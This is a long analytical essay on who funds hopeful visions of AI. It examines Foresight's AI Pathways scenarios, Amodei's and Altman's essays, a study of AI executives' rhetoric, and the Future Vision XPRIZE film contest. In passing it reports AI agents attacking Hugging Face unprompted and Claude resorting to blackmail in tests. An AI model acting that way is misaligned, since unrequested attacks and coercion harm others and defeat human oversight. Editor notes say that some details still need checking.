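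Foresight has many links to cryptocurrency and venture capital. It accepts gifts in Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana. Its appeal to donors includes praise from Juan Benet of Protocol Labs, a company known for a data storage network with its own cryptocurrency. One board member comes from the blockchain company Agoric and two come from investment firms, 100 Plus Capital and Lionheart Ventures. These links don't prove that any of these people or firms gave money. No AI company is known to have funded Existential Hope, although staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind have attended Foresight's workshops.

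Unlike the Future of Life Institute's rules, Foresight's fundraising appeal doesn't exclude money from AI companies. A sponsor who pays $25,000 can help design a series of talks at a Foresight conference, and a donor who gives $30,000 can work with the staff "to support groundbreaking projects of your choosing". In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended funding of more than thirty times that amount.

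Foresight thus openly offers its larger donors a say in which projects it supports, but not in what those projects conclude. According to its *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026), donors may restrict a gift to a particular purpose or period, and the restriction ends when Foresight has fulfilled the purpose or the time has passed. This is normal for a charity, but a gift's purpose can limit in advance what a project argues. If a donor pays for compelling visions of the future, nobody will use the money to argue that such visions do harm.

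### Tools instead of agents

In August 2025 the programme published AI Pathways, two scenarios by Linda Petrini and Erkers that run to 2035. One describes a future built on tool AI and the other a future built on d/acc. Foresight invites readers to criticise both, and its *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes them as "not predictions or endorsements".

Petrini and Erkers use the first scenario to ask whether people could get many of the benefits of AGI without building it. A tool might suggest a thousand molecules for a new drug and predict which are poisonous, while a chemist decides which to make. An AGI could run the whole project by itself. The chemist makes the work slower but can stop it when something looks wrong. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) covers this trade-off between safety and speed.

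If tools took over much of people's work, people would need another source of income. The scenario proposes "capital dividend funds", in which countries and regions own shares in computing centres, robots and automated factories and pay the profits to citizens. If a country with 50 million adults owned £1 trillion of these shares and paid out 4 per cent a year, each adult would get £800 a year. To pay each adult £10,000 a year at the same rate, the fund would need £12.5 trillion. So the dividends could replace wages only if automated industry became enormously valuable and the public owned a large part of it.

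A reader who commented on the Foresight Institute's launch post liked the funds but thought people might need them less at first. If AI took over office work, the reader argued, demand for physical work would rise and lift most people out of poverty, at least until robots could do those jobs too. This could happen, but the office workers who lost their jobs would compete for the physical ones, which would push wages down.

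The scenario reports that "nearly every expert interviewed for this project" preferred a future of this kind, "at least for the near term". This is weak evidence of what experts in general think, because Petrini and Erkers were not running a survey. The same reader had asked people on the Effective Altruism Forum what they wanted, and only one in 39 voted to ban AI agents. Erkers replied that her interviewees mostly saw tool AI as an interim solution, in which people could learn to live with tools and build institutions that can handle AGI before developing it.

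Her argument depends on what other people do in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI would have a 0.6 chance of turning out well if careful people built it now and a 0.8 chance if they prepared for ten years first. But if someone careless built it during those ten years, the chance would be only 0.5. Let q be the chance that this happens. Then:

P(good outcome if careful people wait) = 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q = 0.8 − 0.3q

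Waiting is the better choice only if q is less than two thirds. The experts' preference for tools doesn't keep q below that level, so anyone who wants tool AI as an interim solution needs something that does, such as the limits on computing power that Aguirre proposed in *Keep the Future Human*.

Foresight asked Aguirre to stress-test the scenario in a podcast episode on its incentives, trade-offs and feasibility. He knows the subject well, but he already favoured tool AI. An executive at a company trying to build AGI would have been a tougher critic.

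### Batteries and seed co-ops

The d/acc scenario turns Buterin's philosophy into things a town could build. Neighbourhood solar panels and batteries earn money by trading electricity with the grid, and disconnect from it during a power cut. Local farms and seed co-ops supplement large-scale agriculture so that people can still eat if supplies fail. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, businesses and prediction markets, so that no single institution controls their work.

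Petrini and Erkers are fairly practical about how this would happen. In their scenario, the successful projects stay on the grid because selling services to it pays for them. New sources of income and falling costs make local energy profitable as well as green. This gives ordinary households and companies a reason to meet one of the scenario's conditions, much as Romer's tax would give inventors a reason to do so.

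The reader on the forum objected that batteries are far too expensive for storing several days of electricity. Suppose a battery costs £200 for each kilowatt-hour it can hold and lasts ten years. Each kilowatt-hour it delivers costs about 5p if its owner fills and empties it every day, but nearly £7 if it runs only in three power cuts a year. A battery used for trading every day can therefore pay for itself and also cover a short power cut. But the extra batteries needed to keep a town going for a week would sit idle almost all the time, and somebody would have to pay for them.

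The scenario partly acknowledges this problem, warning of "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup and poor ones remain vulnerable. This is a serious drawback for a philosophy that is supposed to spread power widely. The reader also pointed out that growing food under artificial light is inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise than manage four careers. These objections apply to particular inventions, most of which d/acc could do without.

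Erkers has also discussed combining the two futures. They fit together well in medicine or computer security, where a good tool is often a good defence, but much less well on enforcement. If most companies agree to build only tools, someone has to stop any company that doesn't, and d/acc opposes giving anyone that much power. Buterin's answer was a soft pause that covers every machine or none, whereas a ban on AGI alone would have to distinguish AGI from other AI.

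### Forecasts up to 2030

Metaculus posted questions about milestones in both scenarios. Foresight says on its *AI Pathways* project page that it ran a $5,000 prize for the eight people who wrote the best comments on the questions. The prize ended in November 2025, but anyone can make forecasts until 2030, five years before the scenarios finish.

Few hopeful visions make it so easy for readers to see when events have diverged from them. But questions about milestones don't test the main claim of either scenario. If forecasters saw a 10 per cent chance of any country setting up a capital dividend fund by 2030, we would learn that this part of the scenario is unlikely, but not whether such a fund would reduce poverty. To test such claims in advance, Metaculus would need pairs of questions, such as how many new drugs regulators will approve if the leading companies build only tools, and how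 many if they build AGI.

### Did the funder choose the futures?

Thirteen people contributed to each scenario through interviews or comments on drafts. The tool AI group included Aguirre, Saffron Huang of Anthropic, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, Rif A. Saurous of Google, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped define existential hope in 2015. The d/acc group included Buterin, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, Duettmann and Peterson of Foresight, and people from the cryptocurrency projects Gitcoin and Protocol Labs. Neither group had anyone from a regulator or a trade union, although both scenarios would change how people work. Foresight says the contributors don't necessarily endorse the scenarios.

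The Future of Life Institute probably helped to pay for AI Pathways. The institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists AI Pathways as a sub-project of its own work on hopeful visions, alongside the worldbuilding contest and a course that Foresight ran. The 2023 grants could have covered the cost, but neither organisation gives a figure. The 2026 grant came almost a year too late to have paid for it.

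Both subjects fit the views of the people behind the funding. Aguirre, now the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, still argues for tools under human control in *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, an episode of the institute's podcast. In January 2025 Buterin described d/acc as decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive, and Foresight's project page defines it with the same four adjectives. The Future of Life Institute had worked with Metaculus on an earlier project, also called AI Pathways, which had four scenarios set in 2030 for American policymakers.

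Petrini and Erkers give a different reason for choosing these two futures, which is that people often mention them but rarely explore them in detail. This is plausible, but it's also true of many other futures, including one in which people decide to do without advanced AI, which nobody described in these scenarios or in the worldbuilding contest.

Foresight may also have liked these ideas already. When the Future of Life Institute announced its second grant in October 2023, the month before Buterin published his essay on d/acc, it listed "secure decentralized human AI cooperation" among Foresight's fields of work. If Foresight did already like these ideas, the Future of Life Institute could influence which visions reached the public without giving any instructions.

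There is much less reason to think that the funder dictated the scenarios' conclusions. The scenarios include drawbacks that an advertisement would leave out, such as persistent poverty in the tool AI future. Erkers publicly told a reader that her experts saw tool AI as mostly temporary. The d/acc scenario also promotes a philosophy that Buterin has since used to criticise the Future of Life Institute's own campaigns. A funder that controlled the text might have treated that philosophy less favourably, although Buterin hadn't yet made his criticism public.

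Gentler pressure is harder to rule out. Foresight received another grant eleven months after it published AI Pathways, and an organisation hoping for a second grant has a reason not to annoy the donor who gave the first. Letters between the two organisations, or early drafts with the funder's comments, would show whether this affected AI Pathways.

The scenarios make poor publicity for companies that want to build AGI. In the podcast episode with Erkers, the Future of Life Institute presents both as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI". The three Anthropic and Google employees who contributed to the tool AI scenario helped describe a future in which their employers would have to give up a main goal.

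One of those companies could still call its product a tool, quote the scenario's promises about science, and argue that tools need no regulation, while continuing to build agents. This would be co-optation, because the scenario's benefits depend on people keeping control. There is no sign that any company has tried this, and AI Pathways may be too little known to be worth co-opting. Its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum drew four comments, two of them from the project's own team.

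<!-- Note to the editor: no research page confirmed that Peter Diamandis was a guest, so he is left out. The guest count covers 21 people because no complete guest list was available. Some guests' employers and views (Russell, Chou, Crawford, Pethokoukis) rest on general knowledge and need a check. The two full AI Pathways reports were not available either; their contents here come from passages quoted on the launch post. -->

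## Hopeful essays by the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies also publish hopeful visions. Their financial interest is easy to see without tracing grants, because their companies sell the technology. The best-known examples are by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

### Why Amodei had held back

*Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, begins by explaining why he had rarely written about AI's benefits. He thinks market forces will deliver many of them anyway, but people can still change how large the risks are, so talking about the risks is more useful. He worries that an AI company praising AI will sound like a propagandist, and thinks too much "talking your book" (promoting what you have a stake in) is bad for the soul. He also dislikes leaders who speak like prophets, and thinks talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people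 take the subject less seriously.

Amodei wrote the essay anyway because fear isn't enough to motivate people and "we need hope as well". This is the usual argument for existential hope, but it fits awkwardly with his belief that many of the benefits are nearly inevitable. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) added that accelerationists and safety advocates had both, oddly, failed to give people something inspiring to fight for.

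Admitting that an essay might look like propaganda doesn't stop it from working as propaganda, and may even make readers trust it more. But Amodei also said that Anthropic would probably keep talking a lot about risks, and his four long essays of 2026 are mainly about dangers and policy.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's forecasts start from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In biology, he wants a "virtual biologist" that designs and directs experiments. Much of the speed he promises therefore comes from the AI's independence, which Foresight's tool AI scenario gives up.

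He then asks what would still limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. Cells grow at their own pace, data can be scarce, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and people's habits also slow progress. He therefore rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within days.

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries depend on talent, because the same few researchers make them repeatedly and often could have made them sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Many discoveries don't depend on one another, so millions of AI biologists could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that AI could make such discoveries ten times as fast and fit 50 to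 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, since experiments take time and rarely work on the first attempt.

The step about talent is the weakest in Amodei's argument. A researcher who makes a great discovery also gets money, students and a better laboratory, all of which help with the next one. If these advantages matter more than brilliance, adding brilliance will help less than he expects.

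Amodei's list of results includes preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious disease, curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan to 150 years. He also thinks that cancer deaths could fall by 95 per cent or more, and notes in support that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, they would fall by about 87 per cent in a century (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and a 95 per cent fall would take almost 150 years. Amodei says that the list doesn't rest on a rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

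Some of Amodei's views would please an accelerationist. He thinks that regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, and that regulators should arguably have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months instead of nine. But unlike Bostrom, Ord and Andreessen, he doesn't write about settling other galaxies.

### Poverty, democracy and work

Amodei is less confident about poverty because new technology alone can't overcome corruption and weak institutions. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. In his "dream scenario", developing economies grow by 20 per cent a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per head in 5 to 10 years.

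African incomes would approach China's only at the slow end of that range. Amodei puts African income at about $2,000 per head. Five years of 20 per cent annual growth would raise it to about $5,000 and ten years to about $12,400, close to China's level of roughly $13,000. If the population also grew by 2.5 per cent a year, the figure after ten years would be about $9,700. Amodei does stress that none of this will happen by default.

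He also worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits and fall behind. He rejects coercion and hopes better public understanding of science will help. The head of an AI company would naturally see refusal as a problem, but he doesn't consider that some people might have good reasons for it.

He sees no strong reason to expect AI to help peace and democracy, since it could give dictators better propaganda and surveillance. He proposes an "entente" in which democracies gain a clear lead in AI by "scaling quickly" and keeping advanced chips from their rivals. They would then offer to share the benefits with countries that support them.

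This condition specifies who must meet it, which many hopeful essays don't do. It also happens to suit Anthropic, because a coalition that needs to scale quickly needs American companies to build the models. But Amodei didn't make up the idea to sell AI. He says a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research organisation, sets out roughly the same strategy.

The section on work is the vaguest. Amodei expects that AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economy "will no longer make sense". He thinks a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer, and admits he doesn't know the rest.

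The essay is conditionally optimistic. Amodei describes what could happen "if everything goes right" and says getting there will take enormous effort. But he doesn't estimate how likely that is, and he mentions the possibility that AI won't be aligned but leaves it to discussions of risk. He also names no event that should make companies slow down, and his 2024 plan for protecting democracy required them to hurry.

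### Altman's conditions

Altman had published "The Intelligence Age" a month earlier, on 23 September 2024. He promised that people would soon do things that "would have seemed like magic to our grandparents". In the essay, which Cyzone's *Sam Altman最新雄文* reprints with a Chinese translation, he predicted that people would repair the climate, establish a space colony and discover how physics works. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, reported the forecast that attracted the most attention. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000, superintelligence would arrive between 2030 and 2038.

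Altman admits that AI's effects won't be entirely positive and expects it to disrupt jobs, but his main condition for a good outcome is more computing power. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports his warning that if chips and energy stay scarce, AI could become a tool for the rich and countries could fight wars over it.

Altman may be right about scarcity. But an investor could help meet this condition by paying for OpenAI's data centres. Altman's condition would help the company grow, whereas one such as independent inspection would restrict it. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether Altman had timed the essay to help OpenAI raise more than $6 billion, though he also suggested several innocent explanations, including that Altman had free time.

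In June 2025 Altman went further in "The Gentle Singularity", writing that "the takeoff has started". He expected AI to speed up AI research and robots to help build the factories and data centres for still better AI. He wants researchers to solve alignment first, and then wants companies to make superintelligence cheap and keep any one person, company or country from controlling it. Ars Technica's complaint that he sees only upside is therefore unfair, but he doesn't say who should stop the companies if alignment remains unsolved.

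Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanks Altman for sharing his thoughts but accuses him of trying to convince people that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* is much friendlier, but it also says that Altman means to persuade, starting with his essay's title, which makes superintelligence sound manageable. Since a critic and an admirer both think the essay is meant to reassure, it probably is, though it may not have succeeded.

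| | *Machines of Loving Grace* | "The Intelligence Age" | "The Gentle Singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Up to a century of medical progress in 5 to 10 years | Prosperity for everyone | Rapid change that people can cope with |
| Timing | Starts with powerful AI, perhaps in 2026 | Superintelligence perhaps in "a few thousand days" | Already under way |
| Main condition | People deal with the risks, and democracies lead | Cheap and plentiful computing power | Researchers solve alignment, then everyone gets access |
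| Who must act | AI companies, governments and donors | Whoever builds and pays for chips and power stations | Mostly "we" |
| What should cause a slowdown | Nothing named | Nothing named | Nothing named |

### Fourteen texts by AI executives

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, looked for similar habits across the industry. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology's power to solve social problems. He began with 19 people, including the heads of the largest generative AI companies and partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. In March 2025 he searched for their blog posts, op-eds and book chapters of at least 750 words published since 2017, and found 32. He chose the seven people who had written most extensively and most often, and took two texts from each. The 14 texts include *Machines of Loving Grace*, "The Intelligence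 Age" and Andreessen's manifesto, but "The Gentle Singularity" was published too late to be included.

He then labelled individual sentences. Some labels mark a belief, such as the idea that technology drives progress, and others mark how the author responds to a worry about AI. He counted the labels per 1,000 words, doubled the ones he considered most important, and subtracted the points against the doctrine from the points for it. In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences about technology driving progress, which count double, and four that put too much weight on efficiency. That is three and two per 1,000 words, so the text gets 3 × 2 + 2 = 8 points. Adding 2 points for its responses to worries and subtracting 5 points against the doctrine gives a score of 5.

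In ten of the 14 texts, the author both promised a nearly utopian future and presented technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. Pérez-Urbina argues that this combination makes huge investment seem justified and critics seem like enemies of progress. In 13 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then moved on to managing it, excusing it or proposing a technological solution. Only Andreessen, in his manifesto, acknowledged no risks.

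"The Intelligence Age" is among the texts that express the doctrine most strongly. Pérez-Urbina puts *Machines of Loving Grace* in a milder category, "Benign Techno-Optimism", because Amodei denies that progress is automatic and proposes some solutions that aren't technological. But Pérez-Urbina warns that even this kind of optimism could be a "strategic shield" that lets the industry keep overseeing itself.

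The study helps identify a pattern, but there are reasons to be cautious about its numbers. The 14 texts come from only seven people, and Pérez-Urbina doesn't report that a second person checked his labels. His scoring also assumes some of the conclusion, because a text gets a point for the doctrine when an executive answers a worry with a counter-argument, even a correct one. A technological solution counts double, so an engineer who proposes a better test for deceptive AI scores as more doctrinaire than one who proposes nothing.

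Pérez-Urbina also finds that five of the seven authors expressed the doctrine more strongly in their later text. He compared two texts per author, so the difference may only reflect the occasions for which they were written. Amodei's earlier text was a speech about Anthropic's safety policy at a summit on AI safety, so it contained less about curing cancer. Pérez-Urbina makes this point himself, and doesn't claim to have measured any effect on readers. He recommends checking what executives write against what their companies do.

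### The call to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave people a chance to do this. Amodei asked companies to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet.

He also explained that he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. Slowing down to study them, in his view, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes his idea of checkpoints, at which a company would have to show that a model was safe before developing or releasing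 it further.

However, Amodei still wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, the same timeline his 2024 essay implied if powerful AI arrived in 2026. If companies take an extra year or two, some cures would presumably arrive later. A five-year range may be wide enough to absorb the delay, but he doesn't discuss this.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman agreed with the Anthropic CEO and promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. This was a change of emphasis from July, when Fortune (2026) reported that, for the first time in more than a decade, he was looking beyond superintelligence to "what is the next thing".

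Both companies kept developing advanced AI. OpenAI had raised billions the year before, and Anthropic was still preparing to go public, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes. Amodei had said from the start that he wasn't asking anyone to stop training models.

Anthropic made larger sacrifices eleven weeks later. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it put off training its next model from November to January and stopped releasing new frontier models, the most advanced kind, until it could detect misuse better. It also barred each new frontier model from helping to develop the next one for 14 days, except for safety work. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

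### Sincere condition or good business?

On the kinder interpretation, Amodei was a conditional optimist all along and acted on new evidence. The attack on Hugging Face changed what he wanted companies to do, whereas a booster's confidence hardly changes when safeguards fail. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says that the risks depend on people's choices. He had also become less hopeful about governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If governments are that slow to meet the conditions for a good outcome, an optimist has good reason to give them more time.

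Waiting also weakens Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay could use up half its lead. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also wants the law to let regulators block his own company's models, which Andreessen would reject.

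The less flattering interpretation is that the promises and the warnings advertise the same product. The country of geniuses, presented in 2024 as a way to cure diseases, is a threat in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Quartz, which counted 12 uses of the phrase there, thought the essay also read "as a positioning statement". Either way, readers learn that Anthropic is building something enormously powerful. The promises give customers and investors a reason to pay for it, and the warnings a reason to prefer a careful supplier.

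Rules can protect a company that is ahead, just as a slower pace can. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that leading companies with "armies of lawyers" would write the rules and then keep others out. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of this objection. But a start-up that grew large enough to compete with Anthropic would lose the exemption. Anthropic's own measures are also easy to reverse. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

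Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks acceptably small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building advanced AI to set a good example. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this belief without arguing for it. Amodei may be sincere, but the company's interests could still have shaped his views.

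The evidence supports part of each interpretation. *Machines of Loving Grace* shows that Amodei's optimism was conditional in 2024, but it doesn't contain the condition he acted on in 2026, so he can't claim to have been following a plan he had already published. There is less evidence about Altman. Neither of his essays committed him to slowing down, and he agreed only after his company's agents had caused the incident that Amodei cited.

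The cynical interpretation, like any charge of public relations, is worth little if it fits everything a leader might do. It has to predict something that a sincere leader wouldn't do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere leader in Amodei's position would call for a slowdown with probability 0.8 and an opportunist with probability 0.6. If he made such a call, someone undecided about him would go from 50 to only 57 per cent confident of his sincerity. But suppose that Anthropic held back a finished model for six months while Google overtook it, and that a sincere leader would do this with probability 0.4 and an opportunist with probability 0.05. The same undecided person should then be 89 per cent confident. Holding back the model is much stronger evidence of sincerity because it is so bad for business.

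Such a test could come in several ways. Amodei says that he will extend the training delay if he isn't satisfied with Anthropic's progress by January. Extending it while Google continued to release models would be good evidence of sincerity, but resuming training as soon as a rival caught up, with the security work unfinished, would look bad. If embedded evaluators published a damaging report, people could see whether the company changed its plans. Amodei has also said that federal law shouldn't stop states from passing stricter rules or weaken companies' liability for harm. If Anthropic's lobbyists later asked for either, the contradiction would be public.

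The 14-day wait is harder to judge. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has imposed less than a quarter of that on itself. An opportunist would choose a short wait because it sacrifices little, but a sincere leader might choose one too, because a company that waits alone falls behind, while a law would make every company wait.

Musk, who supported Amodei's call, thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that did this could look cautious to outsiders because it released fewer models, while its own researchers used a withheld model to build a better one. Only an evaluator inside the company could tell whether development had slowed.

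<!-- Note to the editor: the conditions in "The Gentle Singularity" (alignment first, then wide access) and China's income per head rest on general knowledge and need a check. No research page covered either company's model releases after September 2026 or OpenAI's fundraising in 2026, so the comparison with later conduct leaves them out. -->

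## The Future Vision XPRIZE

On 9 March 2026 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened the Future Vision XPRIZE, a contest offering more than $3.5 million for hopeful science fiction films. Technology companies and investors helped pay for it. The contest was aimed at a much wider audience than essays by chief executives, which mostly reach people who already read about AI.

Diamandis set up the XPRIZE Foundation in the 1990s to run large prize competitions. The first offered $10 million for a private flight to space, and a team won it in 2004. The foundation had never run a prize for storytelling before. A film's hopefulness can't be measured the way a spaceflight can, so the people who wrote the brief and picked the winners had far more discretion than usual.

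Entrants had until 15 August to submit a film or trailer of up to three minutes, with a treatment (a prose outline of the full film) of up to 12 pages. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, the official call for entries, allowed live action, animation, AI or a mixture. Observer reports that Diamandis let film-makers use AI for anything except writing the script. The organisers would probably have struggled to enforce this, because a chatbot's script can look much like a person's.

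The winner would get $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million towards a feature film. Four runners-up would get $100,000 each, ten finalists would get $10,000 each, and another $100,000 would be shared out by public vote. These prizes total $3.2 million, a little less than advertised.

*AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026) describes the $2.5 million award as an equity investment, which gives the investor a share of what the film earns. Moonshots, the media and events company behind the contest, calls it a "grant". Because the award was an investment, only about $700,000 of the prize money was an outright gift. If, to use invented terms, the $2.5 million bought half of the profits and the film made a profit of $6 million, the investors would collect $3 million, more than they had put in. Members of the public can also buy stakes through a website called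 Republic Film, where the organisers hope to raise at least another $1 million.

This arrangement slightly weakens the suspicion of propaganda, because people who own part of a film want audiences to pay to see it, and audiences like danger, including danger from machines.

### What Diamandis wanted

Diamandis grew up watching *Star Trek* and wanted the winning film to do for young people what the series had done for him. He told Observer that *Terminator*, *Ex Machina* and *Black Mirror* all show dystopias, and asked why anyone would want to live in such a future.

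*Star Trek* is more conditional in its optimism than his pitch. Its good future arrives after a third world war, its Federation bans genetically enhancing humans, and some of its most frightening villains are part machine. A film-maker who followed it faithfully could include both a catastrophe and a ban on a technology.

Diamandis was open about wanting to calm the public, a motive that critics of hopeful visions usually have to infer. He told Observer that fear of AI was growing and would "lead to social unrest at a significant level". He hoped to "flood" YouTube with positive visions of space habitats, societies full of robots and civilisations that had abolished ageing.

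He may be right about the unrest but wrong about its cause. *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers who portray AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes what people were worried about when the contest opened. The payments company Block had just laid off 4,000 employees, and its chief executive had credited "intelligence tools". Microsoft's head of AI had warned about office jobs, and Anthropic had reported that older and better educated workers could lose their jobs too. None of these worries came from films. A better film might reassure people who fear AI because they have seen *Terminator*, but a trailer about Mars won't help much if they fear for their wages. Whether they take to the streets will then depend more on employers and governments.

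The contest also produced rather little video. The organisers received more than 2,500 entries, though Diamandis had thought 5,000 or even 10,000 applicants were possible. At three minutes each, 2,500 trailers last 125 hours. People upload roughly 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so the trailers amount to about 15 seconds of uploads. Any effect on public opinion would have to come from the few trailers that became popular and, above all, from the feature film.

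Diamandis discussed another purpose for the contest on the Foresight Institute's podcast. Existential Hope's *AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way* presents the contest as a source of optimistic fiction "to train AI on". Language models learn from text that includes decades of stories about scheming machines, and Diamandis connects this to Claude, Anthropic's model, resorting to blackmail. Training on more optimistic stories might therefore make models behave better. One commenter suggested instead that a model recognizes when a test resembles a story about an evil AI and acts as the villain. The two explanations are compatible, since a model must have learned from such stories to imitate them.

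Even if Diamandis is right, the contest can't change the balance of the training data by volume alone. If each entrant wrote 4,000 words, the total would be 10 million words, or one millionth of a training set of 10 trillion. To change the balance, a developer would have to give these stories special weight.

The podcast also connects Foresight's programme to a prize that an accelerationist investor helped to fund. This is an alliance rather than co-optation, because Foresight invited Diamandis and recommended the contest to its own followers. The same newsletter advertised Foresight's AI Futures Challenge, which offered a top prize of $5,000 for a "realistic future where AI has gone well" and came with a free course on how to build one. The film contest offered its winner $2.6 million and didn't ask for realism.

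### Backers and judges

The organisers named their backers without saying how much each one gave. The table lists the main ones.

| Backer | Part in the contest | Business | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Partner, supplier of creative technology | AI models and film-making tools | Mira Lane, a vice-president |
| Salesforce | Presenting sponsor, host of the entrants' online forum | Business software, including AI | John Zissimos, its chief brand officer |
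| ARK Invest and its head, Cathie Wood | Sponsor | Investment in technology companies | None |
| Rod Roddenberry, son of *Star Trek*'s creator | Donor | Entertainment | Himself |
| Jed McCaleb | Donor | Cryptocurrency and aerospace | None |
| Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz | Donor | Venture capital, much of it in AI | None |

Moonshots lists further supporters, including the investor Balaji Srinivasan and the actor Seth Green. Some of them may not have funded the films, because the list covers an event that also included the final of a second contest, for businesses built with Google's Gemini models. Observer, however, names Horowitz and McCaleb as donors to the film prize. Horowitz's business partner wrote the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, so this is the most direct case so far of accelerationist money funding other people's hopeful visions.

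Anyone in the world could enter, so the backers had little control over who took part. But entrants worked at their own expense, and the prizes came to about $280 per trailer, excluding the investment in the winning film. This made the contest a very cheap way for a sponsor to get a large number of cheerful short films.

The backers had more influence through the brief. XPRIZE asked for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity's technology-enabled future". Its call mentions AI only as a film-making tool and as a subject of earlier prizes. Fortune went beyond the official wording in its headline, which described the money as being for films that portray AI "as the hero". Internshala also went further in *Sci-Fi film competition*, a listing for students, which says that films should present technology, especially AI, as the main cause of abundance and not as an existential threat. Google stayed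 closer to XPRIZE's wording in its announcement, asking for an "optimistic, technology-forward future". It also recommended Flow, its AI film-making tool.

An entrant who read only the listing could have thought that films had to praise AI. But the official wording, unlike the rules of the Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest, allowed a film to show a thriving society that had decided against AGI and ran on fusion power. Technology still had to help, so a film about a town that becomes happier after switching off its cameras would probably have failed.

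The brief allowed dark material. Internshala says that a good film needs villains and real harm to people, provided that humanity "ultimately figures it out". Kelley and Inteligencia describe the assignment in much the same way in *Future Vision XPRIZE*. Film-makers could therefore show people struggling to meet the conditions for a good future, but not failing. *Black Mirror* shows them failing, and a viewer would need both kinds of story to see why the struggle matters.

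The judging panel had closer ties to the funders. In August XPRIZE (2026) announced four judges: Lane, Roddenberry, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the novelist Neal Stephenson. One worked for a partner and another was a donor. According to Mega, Zissimos had joined them by the final, so three of the five judges had a tie to a backer. Diamandis hosted the event and did not judge.

These judges saw only five films at the final, however. Kelley and Inteligencia report that Range Media Partners (a talent management and production company), XPRIZE and Google cut the 2,500 entries to 50. Particle.news' *XPRIZE Opens $3.5 Million Future Vision Prize for Optimistic Sci‑Fi on Screen* adds that Range would help to choose the finalists. If a sponsor had wanted to keep awkward films from winning, it would have had the best opportunity in the early rounds.

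After some people complained about the early rounds, XPRIZE added a statement to its call for entries acknowledging concerns about the judging and the content of some videos. It said that a partner managed the reviews and that XPRIZE itself had not been directly involved in judging up to then, but would take an active part in the final phases.

According to the same statement, XPRIZE removed videos "inconsistent with XPRIZE's values" from its YouTube playlist, explaining that some viewers might find them difficult to watch. This is the only clear case of XPRIZE using its control over what was published. The statement doesn't describe the videos, so readers can't tell whether XPRIZE removed them for showing gore or abuse, or for being gloomy.

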